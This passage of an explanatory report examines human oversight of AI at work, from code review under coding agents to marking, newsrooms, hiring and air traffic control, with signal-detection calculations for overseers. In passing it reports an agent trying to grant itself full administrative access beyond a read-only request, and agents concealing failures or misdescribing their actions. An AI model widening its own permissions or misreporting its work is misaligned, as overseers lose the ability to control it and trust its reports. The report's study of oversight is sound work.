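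Quality stayed about the same by the company's usual measures. The share of pull requests merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that reverted (undid) earlier changes fell slightly. Someone who saw only these numbers could conclude that review was working as before.

The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

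The percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were roughly 310 at the end. The number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99, while the number with written comments rose from about 39 to 65. Reviewers were doing more careful work in total, but the code was growing faster than they could read it.

A stable merge rate can't show whether this was harmful. Pull requests are merged when they pass review, so the rate stays high if reviewers become more lenient. Reverts are better evidence because they come later, and He and colleagues reasonably conclude that quality did not drop suddenly. But a revert requires someone to notice a fault and trace it to a particular change, which becomes less likely as fewer people know the code. Reverts also don't reveal code that works today but will be hard to change next year.

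Much of the old review may instead have been unnecessary. If human review falls by a fifth and reverts don't rise, the lost reviews may have caught little, or automated reviewers may now catch the same problems. The study can't rule this out. But people still cared about pull requests labelled as AI-written. The study found that these got about 9 per cent more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merge.

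*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that a typical project reviews almost every change before merging it. In projects that skip some reviews, 69 per cent of agents' pull requests for tests went unreviewed, as did 41 per cent of those reorganising existing code and 25 per cent of those fixing bugs. For pull requests by humans, the unreviewed share was between 8 and 14 per cent for every type. The paper suggests that projects choose what to review based on how risky it looks.

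Reviewers can sensibly choose what to read by risk, but skipping tests may be a mistake. Although a test can't break the website directly, reviewers use its result to decide whether other code is safe. If the agent repairs the O'Brien fault and also writes the test for it, a weak test could pass a faulty repair. A reviewer who accepts that pass without reading the test is relying on the agent's assessment of its own work.

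### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that programmers in Nadia's position will get worse at overseeing the agent over time, or as they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to authorise the agent's steps, follow its plan and foresee side effects while doing her own job, and the agent produces text faster than she can read it. She starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says, and her skills fade from lack of use, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

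"Human Control of AI at Work" also describes a risk that did not exist in those plants. If developers train the next version of the agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may reward confident summaries and simplified plans. These would make the next users even less careful.

Their remedies fall into six groups. Some slow Nadia down at chosen moments, for instance by having her write down which records she expects to change before she sees the agent's command. Others involve choosing which actions need her attention and grouping related changes so that she can review them together. Employers could monitor how she reviews, train her, schedule breaks and regular periods of work without the agent, and stop rewarding her for volume of output. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer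 catches them, much as the Dutch data protection authority suggests for decisions about people.

Monitoring has an obvious drawback, which they acknowledge. An employer that records how long Nadia spends on each approval can use the figure in her performance review, and she can learn to wait ten seconds before clicking. Planted errors are harder to game, but finding them takes some of the attention they are meant to measure. The proposed explicit checks before consequential actions also work only if they are rare, since a hundred of them would recreate the problem.

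This position paper reviews other people's research and offers no new data or test of its remedies. That research supports the claim about attention fairly well, and one finding fits it closely, that testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker, since it comes more from studies of students and essay writers, older forms of automation, and programmers' own accounts. The evidence from medicine is also unsettled. A direct test would measure how well the same programmers find faults, without help, before and after a year of working with agents. The effect on training is plausible, but the paper presents it only as a potential one.

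But experienced users interrupt agents more often, which suggests that people can learn to supervise them. Mitchell and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. That may be true, but it's a forecast. The distinction between attention and skill matters more to an employer, because a tired reviewer needs a break, while one who has forgotten how databases work needs practice or a different job.

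### What to record about control over an agent

Terms such as "approver" and "switch" leave out facts that would decide whether Nadia could save the bookings, such as whether an action can be reversed. A developer can usually restore old code from its history, so finding a fault a day later may be soon enough, but nobody can unsend an email to a guest. Anthropic sampled almost a million actions from its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible, which is a small share but about 8,000 actions. Reversibility also depends on where an action happens. The same delete command is harmless in the test database and serious in the live one, so a list of "safe commands" isn't enough.

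The scope of permission is what the agent can do without asking again. Feng and colleagues treat this separately from autonomy, and point out that an agent with only a calculator could run all day unsupervised and still do very little. Users often grant more than they realise. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Agents can also try to widen their own scope. In one case, an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control, but the automated check stopped it.

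The number of agents per person matters for the same reason as the number of robotaxis per remote assistant. If one agent asks Nadia a question every two minutes, she may have time to think about each. With four agents, she has 30 seconds per question and must remember which task it belongs to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. It calls one group of contributors "fleet operators", which suggests one person directing many agents. Another human formally reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of this group's pull requests, compared with about 80 per cent of pull requests without AI. The group's review rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents can't explain the whole gap. In projects active throughout the period, the group's rate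 fell less, to about 40 per cent.

Finally, a record should state where the approver's information comes from. If Nadia knows only that the agent describes its command as "cleaning up test bookings", her approval adds almost nothing to the agent's own judgement. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures or gave misleading accounts of their actions, but an honest mistake in the description would also mislead Nadia. The approver therefore needs facts from a source other than the agent. Anthropic already gives its automated check some of these facts, such as whether the agent is sending code to a public or private location, and a human approver could use them too.

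The hotel company could define its own term to cover most of this. A "checked deletion" might be one that runs only if a backup from the past hour exists and a developer has seen the database's name and the number of bookings affected, both taken directly from the database. Nadia would see "live" and "4,112 bookings" where she expected a few test records. The company would still have to limit how many such requests each developer receives, or she might confirm this one too.

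## Teachers, editors and office staff who check AI output

Suppose Joanna, a history teacher, has 480 exam answers to mark. Last year she marked at home, finished every answer to the first question before starting the second, and left the hard ones until the morning. This year the school has software that proposes the marks. No mark counts until Joanna confirms it, and she can change any mark without asking anyone. But the program chooses the order, shows her one answer at a time and sets a pace of one decision every 40 seconds. If she falls behind, her head of department gets a message.

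The school can truthfully tell parents that a teacher has the final say. Joanna has control over the AI system because she can change what it produces. But she has lost much of her job control, which is a worker's say over the pace, method and order of their work.

Losing job control can also weaken Joanna's control over the software. Suppose the program takes a mark off a pupil who wrote that the Bolsheviks seized power in October 1917, because the mark scheme says November. Both dates are right, since Russia still used an older calendar. Joanna can restore the mark in two clicks, but she can't check whether other pupils lost the same mark, because the program doesn't let her leave the queue.

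### Checking marks in 20 minutes

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops in which Cedric Faas and his colleagues asked a total of 12 experienced graders, half from computer science and half from psychology, to check an AI system's marks. Each grader received 82 answers, the points an OpenAI model had given each answer, and a sample solution. They had 20 minutes, or just under 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a human overseer.

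Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the software's. Looking back, they thought this saved no effort and they could never have finished that way. They preferred to check only some of the answers. One strategy was to check answers with full points, no points or unusual content, where they expected the software to do worst. Another was to look for students who might fail because of a harsh mark. Some participants picked the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

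The strategies that felt best to participants may not catch the most mistakes. One participant searched for undeserved points and felt bad about taking them away, while another tried to save students from failing unfairly and had a better experience. An exam board would want to find both kinds of mistake. The researchers recorded how participants felt about each strategy but not how many wrong marks it uncovered, so the workshops don't show which strategy a university should use.

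In the discussions, participants wanted four things: to understand their role, to understand what the software could do and how it reached its marks, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with other people or with the AI system. They then built paper models of a better interface. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny answers with other tutors, and another wanted a penguin that danced when a student did well.

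Two groups of participants also gave up some control on purpose. They left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark and kept only one for finishing the whole batch, to avoid slipping back into grading everything. The overseer still had a gate for the batch but now had a switch for any single mark.

Some designs let the overseer ask the software to mark an answer again but not change the mark themselves. This makes the overseer's role clearer, but they can't fix the mark if the software repeats its mistake. It could also create legal problems if Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to the grading system, because overseers must then be able to override its output.

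### What makes checking a good job

Faas and his colleagues compared these findings with SMART, a model of work design that Parker and Knight published in 2024 to bring together decades of research on what makes jobs satisfying. The name stands for five characteristics of good work:

- Stimulating: the work is varied and gives people problems to solve.
- Mastery: people know what their task is, how it fits into the whole and how well they are doing it.
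- Autonomous: people have a say over when and how they work, and over their decisions.
- Relational: people have contact with others and can see that their work benefits someone.
- Tolerable: the workload is manageable, and its demands do not conflict with one another or with life at home.

Job control belongs mostly under "autonomous", though a quota like Joanna's also makes work less tolerable. The workshop participants were free to check the answers in any order and by any method, but they were not content, because they were unsure whether they were supposed to grade or to oversee. Some felt so responsible for every mark that they would have worked at the weekend to finish the job.

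The researchers derived twelve points for designers to consider, two or three for each characteristic. They did not present them as rules, because the points can conflict. For example, showing overseers how many answers they have not yet checked gives them feedback on their progress, but it may also push them back into checking everything. Employers have a practical reason to care, because a bored or exhausted overseer may lack the self-control and intentions that effective oversight requires.

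### A semester of reading chat logs

The workshops lasted only a few hours and did not affect anyone's grade. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) studied oversight as part of a real job by following eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course had an AI learning assistant that 159 students could use to discuss their exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and write down how the assistant should have behaved.

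The tutors' situation was almost the reverse of Joanna's. They had much freedom in how they did the reviews and found the workload manageable, but they had very little control over the assistant. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before it affected students, so the team used the feedback to change the assistant only once, in the ninth week. Until then the tutors wrote comments every week without seeing any result. They found the work repetitive, and one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

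This was action research, in which researchers try to improve a situation while they study it. The team sat in on weekly meetings, handed out four questionnaires and held workshops after six and twelve weeks. It made six changes between the workshops, five to the tutors' software and one to the assistant.

| Change | What the tutors made of it |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations, for instance by length | They liked being able to pick the more interesting ones |
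| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | They liked it, and one said it created "a sense of community" |
| An inbox with comments on their feedback | They valued the comments but wanted them more often |
| A list of conversations saved for later | They said little about it, though one used it to bring cases to colleagues |
| Messages to students | Some used them to step in more directly, but students could not reply |
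| New instructions for the assistant, based on their feedback | They were glad to see an effect but wanted it to continue |

The tutors used the new version for about three weeks. Seven of the eight gave the work a higher score for mastery than before, and the eighth gave the same score. But seven rated its relational side the same or lower, even though they had praised the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suspect that the page made tutors notice how little contact the work otherwise offered. The scores can't show what caused either result, because there were only eight tutors and no comparison group, and the end of the semester was approaching.

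The workshops and meetings are more informative about what the changes failed to fix. Tutors still doubted that their comments mattered, and a filter or inbox could not change that while the comments rarely reached the assistant. Tutors also contradicted themselves, and one noticed that they had criticised something in one chat and the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can show people where their judgements differ but cannot supply the standard, so someone in charge of the course has to decide how the assistant should behave. Joanna does have a standard, her mark scheme, although it is wrong about October.

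Some tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, which made the job more rewarding. The researchers warn that tutors who learn this way could also lose some independence, as with the clinician who learned from an early-warning system.

### Who decides and who has to answer

Many office workers are in a weaker position than Joanna or the tutors. For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 people in the United States who had used a workplace AI system for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in what the study calls management, which included a recruiting director and two crew members at a chain. Each interview took about 90 minutes at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of how they used the system. The researchers then compared who made the decisions in each job and who had to justify them, and found three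 positions that an AI system can occupy.

| Position of the AI system | Who decides | Who has to answer | What workers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, such as software that marks possible problems on a scan | The clinician | The clinician | Warnings about when the software may be unreliable, with detail suited to their experience |
| Arbiter, such as software that approves or refuses loans | The software | The banker, who faces the customer | Reasons and next steps to pass on, and a way to add missing circumstances |
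| Manager, such as software that assigns shifts or recommends candidates | The software sets the expected course | The worker, above all for departing from it | A way to question patterns over time, and people to discuss them with |

The bankers had the least control over the decision. One described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and he could not tell them why. Others knew of bankruptcies that followed a medical crisis or a natural disaster, but the software gave them little opportunity to record the cause. Lee and colleagues call the mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that a worker answers for a decision that the software has made. A better explanation would help the banker talk to the customer but would not let the banker correct the refusal.

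Job control is most at risk when software acts as a manager. At the chain, the software assigned people to stations, and someone came in once a week to check that the crew followed its assignments. One crew member wondered why the same colleague was always at the bar and whether the software favoured faster workers. To find out, the crew would have needed to see several weeks of assignments. Crew members also missed talking to their human managers, who had let them negotiate exceptions.

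The recruiting director's case is closer to Joanna's. His team can choose a different candidate from the one the software recommends, so the team has formal control over the output. But the recommendation is the starting point, and team members have to defend their choice to the others only if they disagree with it. The software may change how people in that position do their jobs even if they keep the right to overrule it.

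But more job control is not always better. A supply chain analyst in the study complained that colleagues who ignored the software disrupted everyone else's work. When tasks depend on one another, somebody has to coordinate them, and it may be reasonable to make staff follow a schedule they dislike. They have a stronger complaint if nobody can explain to them how the schedule was made or change it when it is unfair.

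The three positions help identify who carries the blame, but they may not sort whole systems as neatly as Lee and colleagues suggest. Joanna's program is an assistant when it proposes a mark and a manager when it sets her pace. Almost all the people interviewed about each position also came from one line of work, so the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether bankers wanted different things from doctors because the software decided for them or because banking is different from medicine.

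### Editorial control

Newsrooms already used the term "editorial control" for control over other people's output. An editor decides what to publish and answers for it, even if a reporter wrote every word. The European Union's AI Act now relies on this concept. Publishers do not have to disclose that AI generated a text on a matter of public interest if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person holds editorial responsibility for it.

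Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, interviewed 16 media professionals (ten in Germany, four in China and two in Malaysia). Most were happy to let AI change a story's length, language or tone, but wanted people to keep control of its meaning. These are hard to separate, because a small change in wording can alter the meaning. One broadcaster's producer pointed out that listeners may hear "they opened their shops again" as neutral, while "they could open their shops again" hints that something had stopped the owners before.

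An editor who reads the text can see a changed word, but not a source that the AI tool never showed the reporter. One journalist in China found that her AI tool missed material in Arabic and posts on WeChat, and that it once answered her research question entirely from her own earlier articles. Yu and colleagues also asked three AI systems about a German investigation that was freely available online. Two failed to find the relevant figures and the third gave wrong ones, but all three answered correctly when given the page's address.

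Reporters overlooked sources long before AI, and the study did not compare these tools with ordinary search engines, so it does not show that the tools miss more sources. Its better point is that a fluent summary hides what is missing. A reporter can see when every link in a list comes from the same two newspapers, but this is harder to notice in three smooth paragraphs.

The reporters' freedom to choose their own tools adds to the problem. A journalist at a public broadcaster used a personal AI assistant because the official one did not do everything she needed. This gave her more job control, but her employer knew less about how she found her material. A ban might only make such use harder to detect, unless the official tool improved.

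Rewriting a text for different audiences is a second weak point. Yu and colleagues had language models rewrite 12 articles for five audiences. The rewrites kept the main idea, but only about three-quarters of the facts and qualifications that the researchers considered essential. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised this share by only about five percentage points. When one model rewrote articles for language learners and for specialists, about a third of the essential points found in either version appeared in only one of them.

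An editor who approves the original article has not approved every version that readers will see. One manager imagined a thousand versions for a thousand users and thought nobody could read them all. Programmers have a similar problem with the volume of code, but they can run tests on it, whereas a newspaper's readers cannot test whether a caveat has disappeared. The label "under editorial control" would be more informative if the newspaper also stated whether an editor had read the version each reader receives.

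Responsibility has not shifted with these choices. Six participants, mostly responding to hypothetical cases, held a human author or editor responsible for AI mistakes. One also knew of a journalist who had lost her position over an AI-generated picture in a news report. A junior reporter said they could verify only so much on their pay. Yu and colleagues warn that putting all the responsibility on front-line staff could create another moral crumple zone.

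### Six levels of intervention

An editor can't correct a thousand versions one at a time, but could change the instructions that produce them. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) distinguishes an intervention, a temporary change after which the system goes back to normal, from a reconfiguration, which is permanent. Most writers on oversight use "intervention" more broadly. Some lorry drivers, for example, switch off their automatic emergency brake where cars cut in from a slip road, and then forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the brake for a short time would be an intervention in Herrmann's sense.

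Herrmann separates real-time work, such as supervising a car as it parks, from case-by-case work, such as reviewing orders or claims. He ranks interventions in both by mental effort, which he thinks depends mainly on how much planning they need. The real-time examples below are his, and the others apply his levels to the date that Joanna's software got wrong.

| Level | What the person does | Real-time work | Joanna's case-by-case work |
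|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the process or rejects a result for now | Stops a car from parking until some children have passed | Sets the answer aside until she has asked a colleague |
| 2 | Takes over, or changes one result | Drives past a construction site | Restores the lost mark |
| 3 | Changes data or rules for the present case | Makes the car go slower through beautiful scenery | Adds the October date to the mark scheme for this answer and has the software mark it again |
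| 4 | Changes them to see what happens | Raises the threshold for a heating alarm to see whether it was false | Tries several wordings of the rule on this answer |
| 5 | Changes them for a future period or type of case | Reduces garden watering for some days | Has the software accept both dates for the rest of this exam |
| 6 | Changes several connected processes or cases | Delays several household appliances until the sun is out | Does the same after working out how it affects the grade boundaries |

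The ranking comes from a psychological theory about how people plan their actions, and Herrmann has not tested it. The ranking also leaves out the effort of noticing that something is wrong. Restoring a mark is easy, but Joanna first has to read the answer and remember the Russian calendar. In case-by-case work like hers, most of the effort may come before the intervention, whereas in real-time work the trouble is often visible, as when children walk towards the car.

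The levels are still useful for describing what a job allows. Herrmann argues that people who keep making the same correction should be able to have the system changed, and that many employees will only dare to reject its results if their organisation supports them. The recruiting director's account suggests he is right about the second point. At 40 seconds an answer, Joanna has time for little beyond the first two levels, so if 60 pupils wrote "October", she has to restore the same mark 60 times. Changing the rule for the rest of the exam might take her five minutes, but the program would record that she had fallen seven answers behind.

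## Assessing control in a given workplace

A school that wants to know how much control Joanna has over its marking software must also consider the people who set her pace, wrote the mark scheme and decided that she may not leave the queue. One of them may be better placed than she is to notice that the software takes a mark off everyone who writes "October". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for recording who watches an AI system and what they can do about it. The template came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers tried to agree on what human oversight involves.

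### The task and its overseers

Gaube and colleagues divide a workplace into two layers. The task layer contains the work itself, the AI system, anyone who does the work with it, and the organisation's rules. The oversight layer contains the people who watch that work and step in to reduce risk, with their own goals, tools and rules. Marking an answer belongs to the task layer, while looking for faults in the software's marking belongs to the oversight layer. The layers describe roles, so Joanna can be in both. An assessor should still record her two roles separately, because she may have time for one but not the other.

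Oversight also happens at different speeds. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when Joanna restores a mark. In systemic oversight, people look at many outputs over days or weeks and then change the software, the training or the job. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. In each case, overseers monitor the work, assess the risk, decide, intervene and then observe the effect. If the results do reach the overseer, this is a loop in the engineering sense, which Wilson and colleagues found missing from most decision systems.

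Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding aims for oversight. In handover, people take over when the software fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, they must notice when a system that still seems to work has produced something wrong, and decide whether to override it. In synergy, they must correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone reliably enough that people and software together do better than either would alone. Each aim requires a better result than the last, but not necessarily more effort, since Bainbridge's plant operators found taking over harder than almost anything else they did. Distinguishing the aims prevents the common mistake of treating evidence for one as evidence for another. For example, a robotaxi company's record of answering cars' requests within seconds is evidence about handover, but it doesn't show that staff would notice if a car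 had misread a sign and sent no request.

The template turns this into a form. For each kind of oversight, the assessor records the overseers' skills, authority, responsibilities and intentions. These largely match the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. The assessor also records what signals the overseers receive, how often they look, how they decide and what they can do. Teams of co-authors filled in the form for air traffic control, hiring, automated insulin delivery and diagnosis from head scans.

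### In the control room

An air traffic controller guides the aircraft in one sector of airspace and hands each one to a colleague when it leaves the sector. Software predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecasts each aircraft's path, warns of collisions and recommends ways to avoid them. Its recommendations can be wrong if the software lacks information that the controller has, or if the solution to one conflict creates another.

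| Who oversees | What they watch, and when | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Predictions and warnings for one sector, continuously | Accept, change or ignore a recommendation, or switch off a function and work by hand |
| Supervisor | Several sectors during a shift, including how busy each controller is | Merge or split sectors, move work between controllers, switch off a faulty system |
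| Experienced controllers, engineers and developers | Error patterns and reports, every week or month and after an incident | Find the cause, change the software, retrain the model |
| Compliance officers and auditors | Logs, audits and incident reports, on a schedule and after serious incidents | Demand evidence, order corrections, suspend a system or a person |

Suppose the software predicts that two aircraft will pass too close to each other and recommends that one of them descend. The controller has just radioed a third aircraft to climb into the path of that descent, and the software has no record of it. She ignores the recommendation and turns the aircraft instead. Her decision protects the people on board, but the next controller may get the same bad advice. If the supervisor hears of similar cases from three sectors, he can switch off the recommendations for the rest of the shift.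 Engineers can then replay the logs to find out why the software missed the radio message. They often have to run a correction in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it.

Aircraft cannot pause in mid-air, so a stop button like the one mentioned in Article 14 of the AI Act helps only if air traffic controllers have another way to guide the traffic. Many organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft. An assessor should ask what happens after someone presses the button and when the controllers last practised that procedure.

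The air traffic team listed heavy workload and unclear responsibilities between controller and supervisor as two ways real-time oversight could fail. In the example, the controller may think her supervisor has already seen the pattern, while he waits for someone to report it.

### In the hiring department

In the hiring example, applicants record video answers to interview questions. Software trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants transcribes the answers and scores each person from 0 to 100 for how well they fit the job. It makes more transcription mistakes when the sound is poor, and more still if the applicant's first language isn't English. These mistakes can lower the score.

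A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite. As the real-time overseer, she also has to judge whether each applicant's score is usable. Technicians monitor the software's overall performance, including differences between groups of applicants. Compliance officers decide whether the problems others report amount to unfairness.

Gaube and colleagues say that filling in the form for this case revealed a risk of diffused responsibility between two designated overseers, meaning that each might leave a problem to the other. This risk is plausible, but the published form doesn't show it clearly. The form lists three overseeing roles, gives no figures for when anyone should act, and does not mention diffused responsibility among the risks, although the form for head scans does.

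Suppose Tomasz, whose first language is Polish, records his answers on a cheap microphone and gets a score of 41. The transcript is just good enough not to trigger a warning, and the manager assumes that the technicians would have told her if the software scored Polish speakers unfairly. The technicians compare average scores, but only nine Polish speakers applied this month, too few to tell a fault from chance. The compliance officers have received no report. Everyone has done the tasks listed for them on the form, but nobody has listened to the recording.

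The company could fix this by naming one person to listen to recordings with doubtful sound and specifying how many to review and by what date. It should also examine the warning tool, which monitors the word error rate, the share of words that a transcript gets wrong. Calculating that rate requires a correct transcript for comparison, which the company won't have for a new applicant unless somebody types it. Otherwise, the tool can only estimate the rate, and the estimate may be least reliable for the accents that cause the trouble.

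### What a completed form leaves out

The two workplaces differ most in what the overseers learn from their mistakes. A controller will often see within minutes whether two aircraft have passed safely. The hiring manager never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job, so she could turn away good people for years and still think well of the software. Controllers can also check a prediction against their radar and what the pilot tells them. The manager has the recording, but watching it takes time, and she answers to her group leader for filling posts quickly.

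In the insulin example, the overseer is usually the patient. She can compare the device's readings with how she feels, and she has a strong reason to pay attention because her own health is at risk. However, the pump also adjusts her dose while she sleeps. A hiring manager has less reason to pay attention, because the manager loses very little if the software treats Tomasz unfairly.

The workplaces also differ in who can stop the software. Controllers can switch off a faulty function themselves. The hiring manager can only disregard scores for her own applicants, while the technicians and compliance officers, who may never meet an applicant, can stop the whole system. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that participants in the Dagstuhl seminar found it hard to define a "safe state" for work such as hiring. If the technicians stop the software on Friday,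 for example, some of the people it scored on Thursday may already have received rejections.

The template can record all of these differences, but it cannot show whether the entries are true. "May override the system" looks the same on the form for a controller who does it every day and for a loan officer such as Ruben whose manager never agrees. The hiring form records that real-time overseers have limited time, but not whether they have 40 seconds or ten minutes per applicant. Users may also leave out whatever they consider irrelevant. The insulin form has no section on compliance oversight, although regulators control such devices closely. This flexibility suits researchers who want to try the template in many fields, but it also lets an employer skip awkward sections.

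Gaube and colleagues tried out the template by filling it in themselves and concluded that it revealed hidden risks. They did not compare workplaces that used it with workplaces that didn't. The air traffic team added a list of measures, with safety incidents first and late arrivals second. These measures reflect the performance of the whole system, including the pilots and the backup equipment. If the software rarely gives dangerous advice, a controller who misses half of the dangerous advice could have the same clean record as one who catches all of it.

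### Catching errors and raising false alarms

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying overseers with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make judgments such as whether a faint tone was present. An overseer's hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that she overrides, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that she overrides. An assessor needs both, because someone who overrides everything has a perfect hit rate.

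Suppose the insurer's claims handler checks 1,000 drafts that each say only "pay" or "refuse", and 50 of them are wrong. She catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones, so she corrects 40 and misses 10. She also overrides 10 per cent of the 950 correct drafts, which creates 95 new errors. Customers therefore receive 105 wrong decisions, more than double the 50 they would have received if the insurer had sent the drafts unchecked. The European Union's data protection supervisor has warned that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

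The theory separates two possible reasons for her poor result. Each draft makes her more or less suspicious. Wrong drafts tend to look more suspicious than correct ones, but the groups overlap, because some correct drafts look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Her sensitivity is her ability to tell the groups apart. In the standard version of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, and sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

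d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For the handler, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 2.1.

Her criterion is the level of suspicion at which she overrides a draft. It lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average for correct drafts. If she raises it, she misses more wrong drafts but spoils fewer correct ones. When both kinds of error are equally costly, she should override a draft only if it is more likely to be wrong than right. Correct drafts outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so she needs a level of suspicion that is 19 times as likely to come from a wrong draft as from a correct one. The best criterion is then

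d′/2 + ln(19)/d′ = 1.06 + 1.39 = 2.45

standard deviations above the average for correct drafts. At that point she would override hardly any correct drafts, but she would also catch little more than a third of the wrong ones.

| Who checks the 1,000 drafts | Wrong drafts caught | Correct drafts overridden | Wrong decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| The handler as she works now | 40 | 95 | 105 |
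| The handler with the best criterion | About 19 | About 7 | About 38 |
| A more sensitive handler (d′ = 3) with the best criterion for her | About 35 | About 6 | About 21 |

An auditor who looked only at the hit rate would choose the arrangement that leaves the most errors. The software's accuracy also matters, because with her present habits the handler reduces the number of errors only if more than one draft in nine is wrong. If the insurer buys better software and changes nothing else, she can end up adding more errors than she removes, even though she works as well as before.

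The assumption that both errors do equal harm is a strong one, though. If missing a wrong draft does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as overriding a correct one, the insurer is better off with the handler than without her. If it does about 12 times as much harm, her present criterion is the best she can use. Nadia also faces unequal harms when she decides whether to let her coding agent delete records, since refusing a harmless command wastes a minute of her time and approving a dangerous one could lose the company its bookings.

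Telling staff to be more sceptical probably only moves the criterion, whereas better evidence or more time can improve sensitivity. Before choosing between two screen designs, an employer can measure sensitivity with each. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments of this kind on how the presentation of information affects people who check what an AI system has extracted.

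The calculation also requires knowing which outputs are wrong. Langer and colleagues point out that people must choose a standard of fairness before they can identify unfair outputs. One company might call Tomasz's score unfair because Polish speakers get lower scores on average. Another might call it unfair only if Polish speakers get lower scores than equally qualified people who don't speak Polish. The same override could therefore count as a hit at one company and a false alarm at the other.

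### Whether people and AI do better together

Most real overseers do less harm than this handler but help less than her employer hopes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

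The averages combine two very different results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, and beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73 per cent accurate on each of two tasks. People identified 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. They correctly classified only 55 per cent of hotel reviews as real or fake alone and 69 per cent with help, so they would have done better on the reviews by accepting every AI suggestion.

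Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, oversight is probably weaker when a company buys software because it outperforms its staff. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, as in many of the arrangements that companies call "human in the loop".

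Those experiments mostly tested older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reviewed 420 papers on generative AI, such as chatbots, and found much the same. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but trailed whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison, because most researchers never measured how the AI performed alone. Excluding the experiments that fitted the overall pattern worst reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

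The newer analysis suggests that combinations of people and AI do better when each handles different parts of a task, as they would if software cleared some mammograms and radiologists read the rest. Gains over people working alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, although the 2024 analysis had found no such effect. Both findings are associations, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. AI agents also searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the figures. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and an agent built on another company's model agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which full papers to include, a respectable rate that still leaves room for error.

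An employer that measures its staff's performance before and after introducing a system will probably see the improvement over people alone but miss any shortfall against the system alone. To see both, it also has to run the system on the same cases without anyone correcting it, and keep those results away from customers. If the system does better alone, the employer may still have good reason to keep a person in charge. The experiments measured outcomes such as accuracy and speed, not whether someone can explain a refusal to a customer or stop the system when it starts to fail in a new way. The employer should then state its reason rather than claim that the person makes the decisions more accurate.

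### What each measure reveals

A full experiment is expensive, so most assessors will start with existing records. The override rate is usually the easiest figure to obtain. The claims handler now overrides 135 drafts in 1,000 and would override about 25 with the best criterion, so a company that treated frequent overrides as a sign of independence would reward the worse performance. Someone who overrode 135 drafts at random would match her rate but leave about 170 wrong decisions, compared with her 105. The rate is more useful for spotting changes. If it falls from 13 per cent to 3 per cent in the month after a new quota, and the software hasn't changed, the assessor has reason to ask why.

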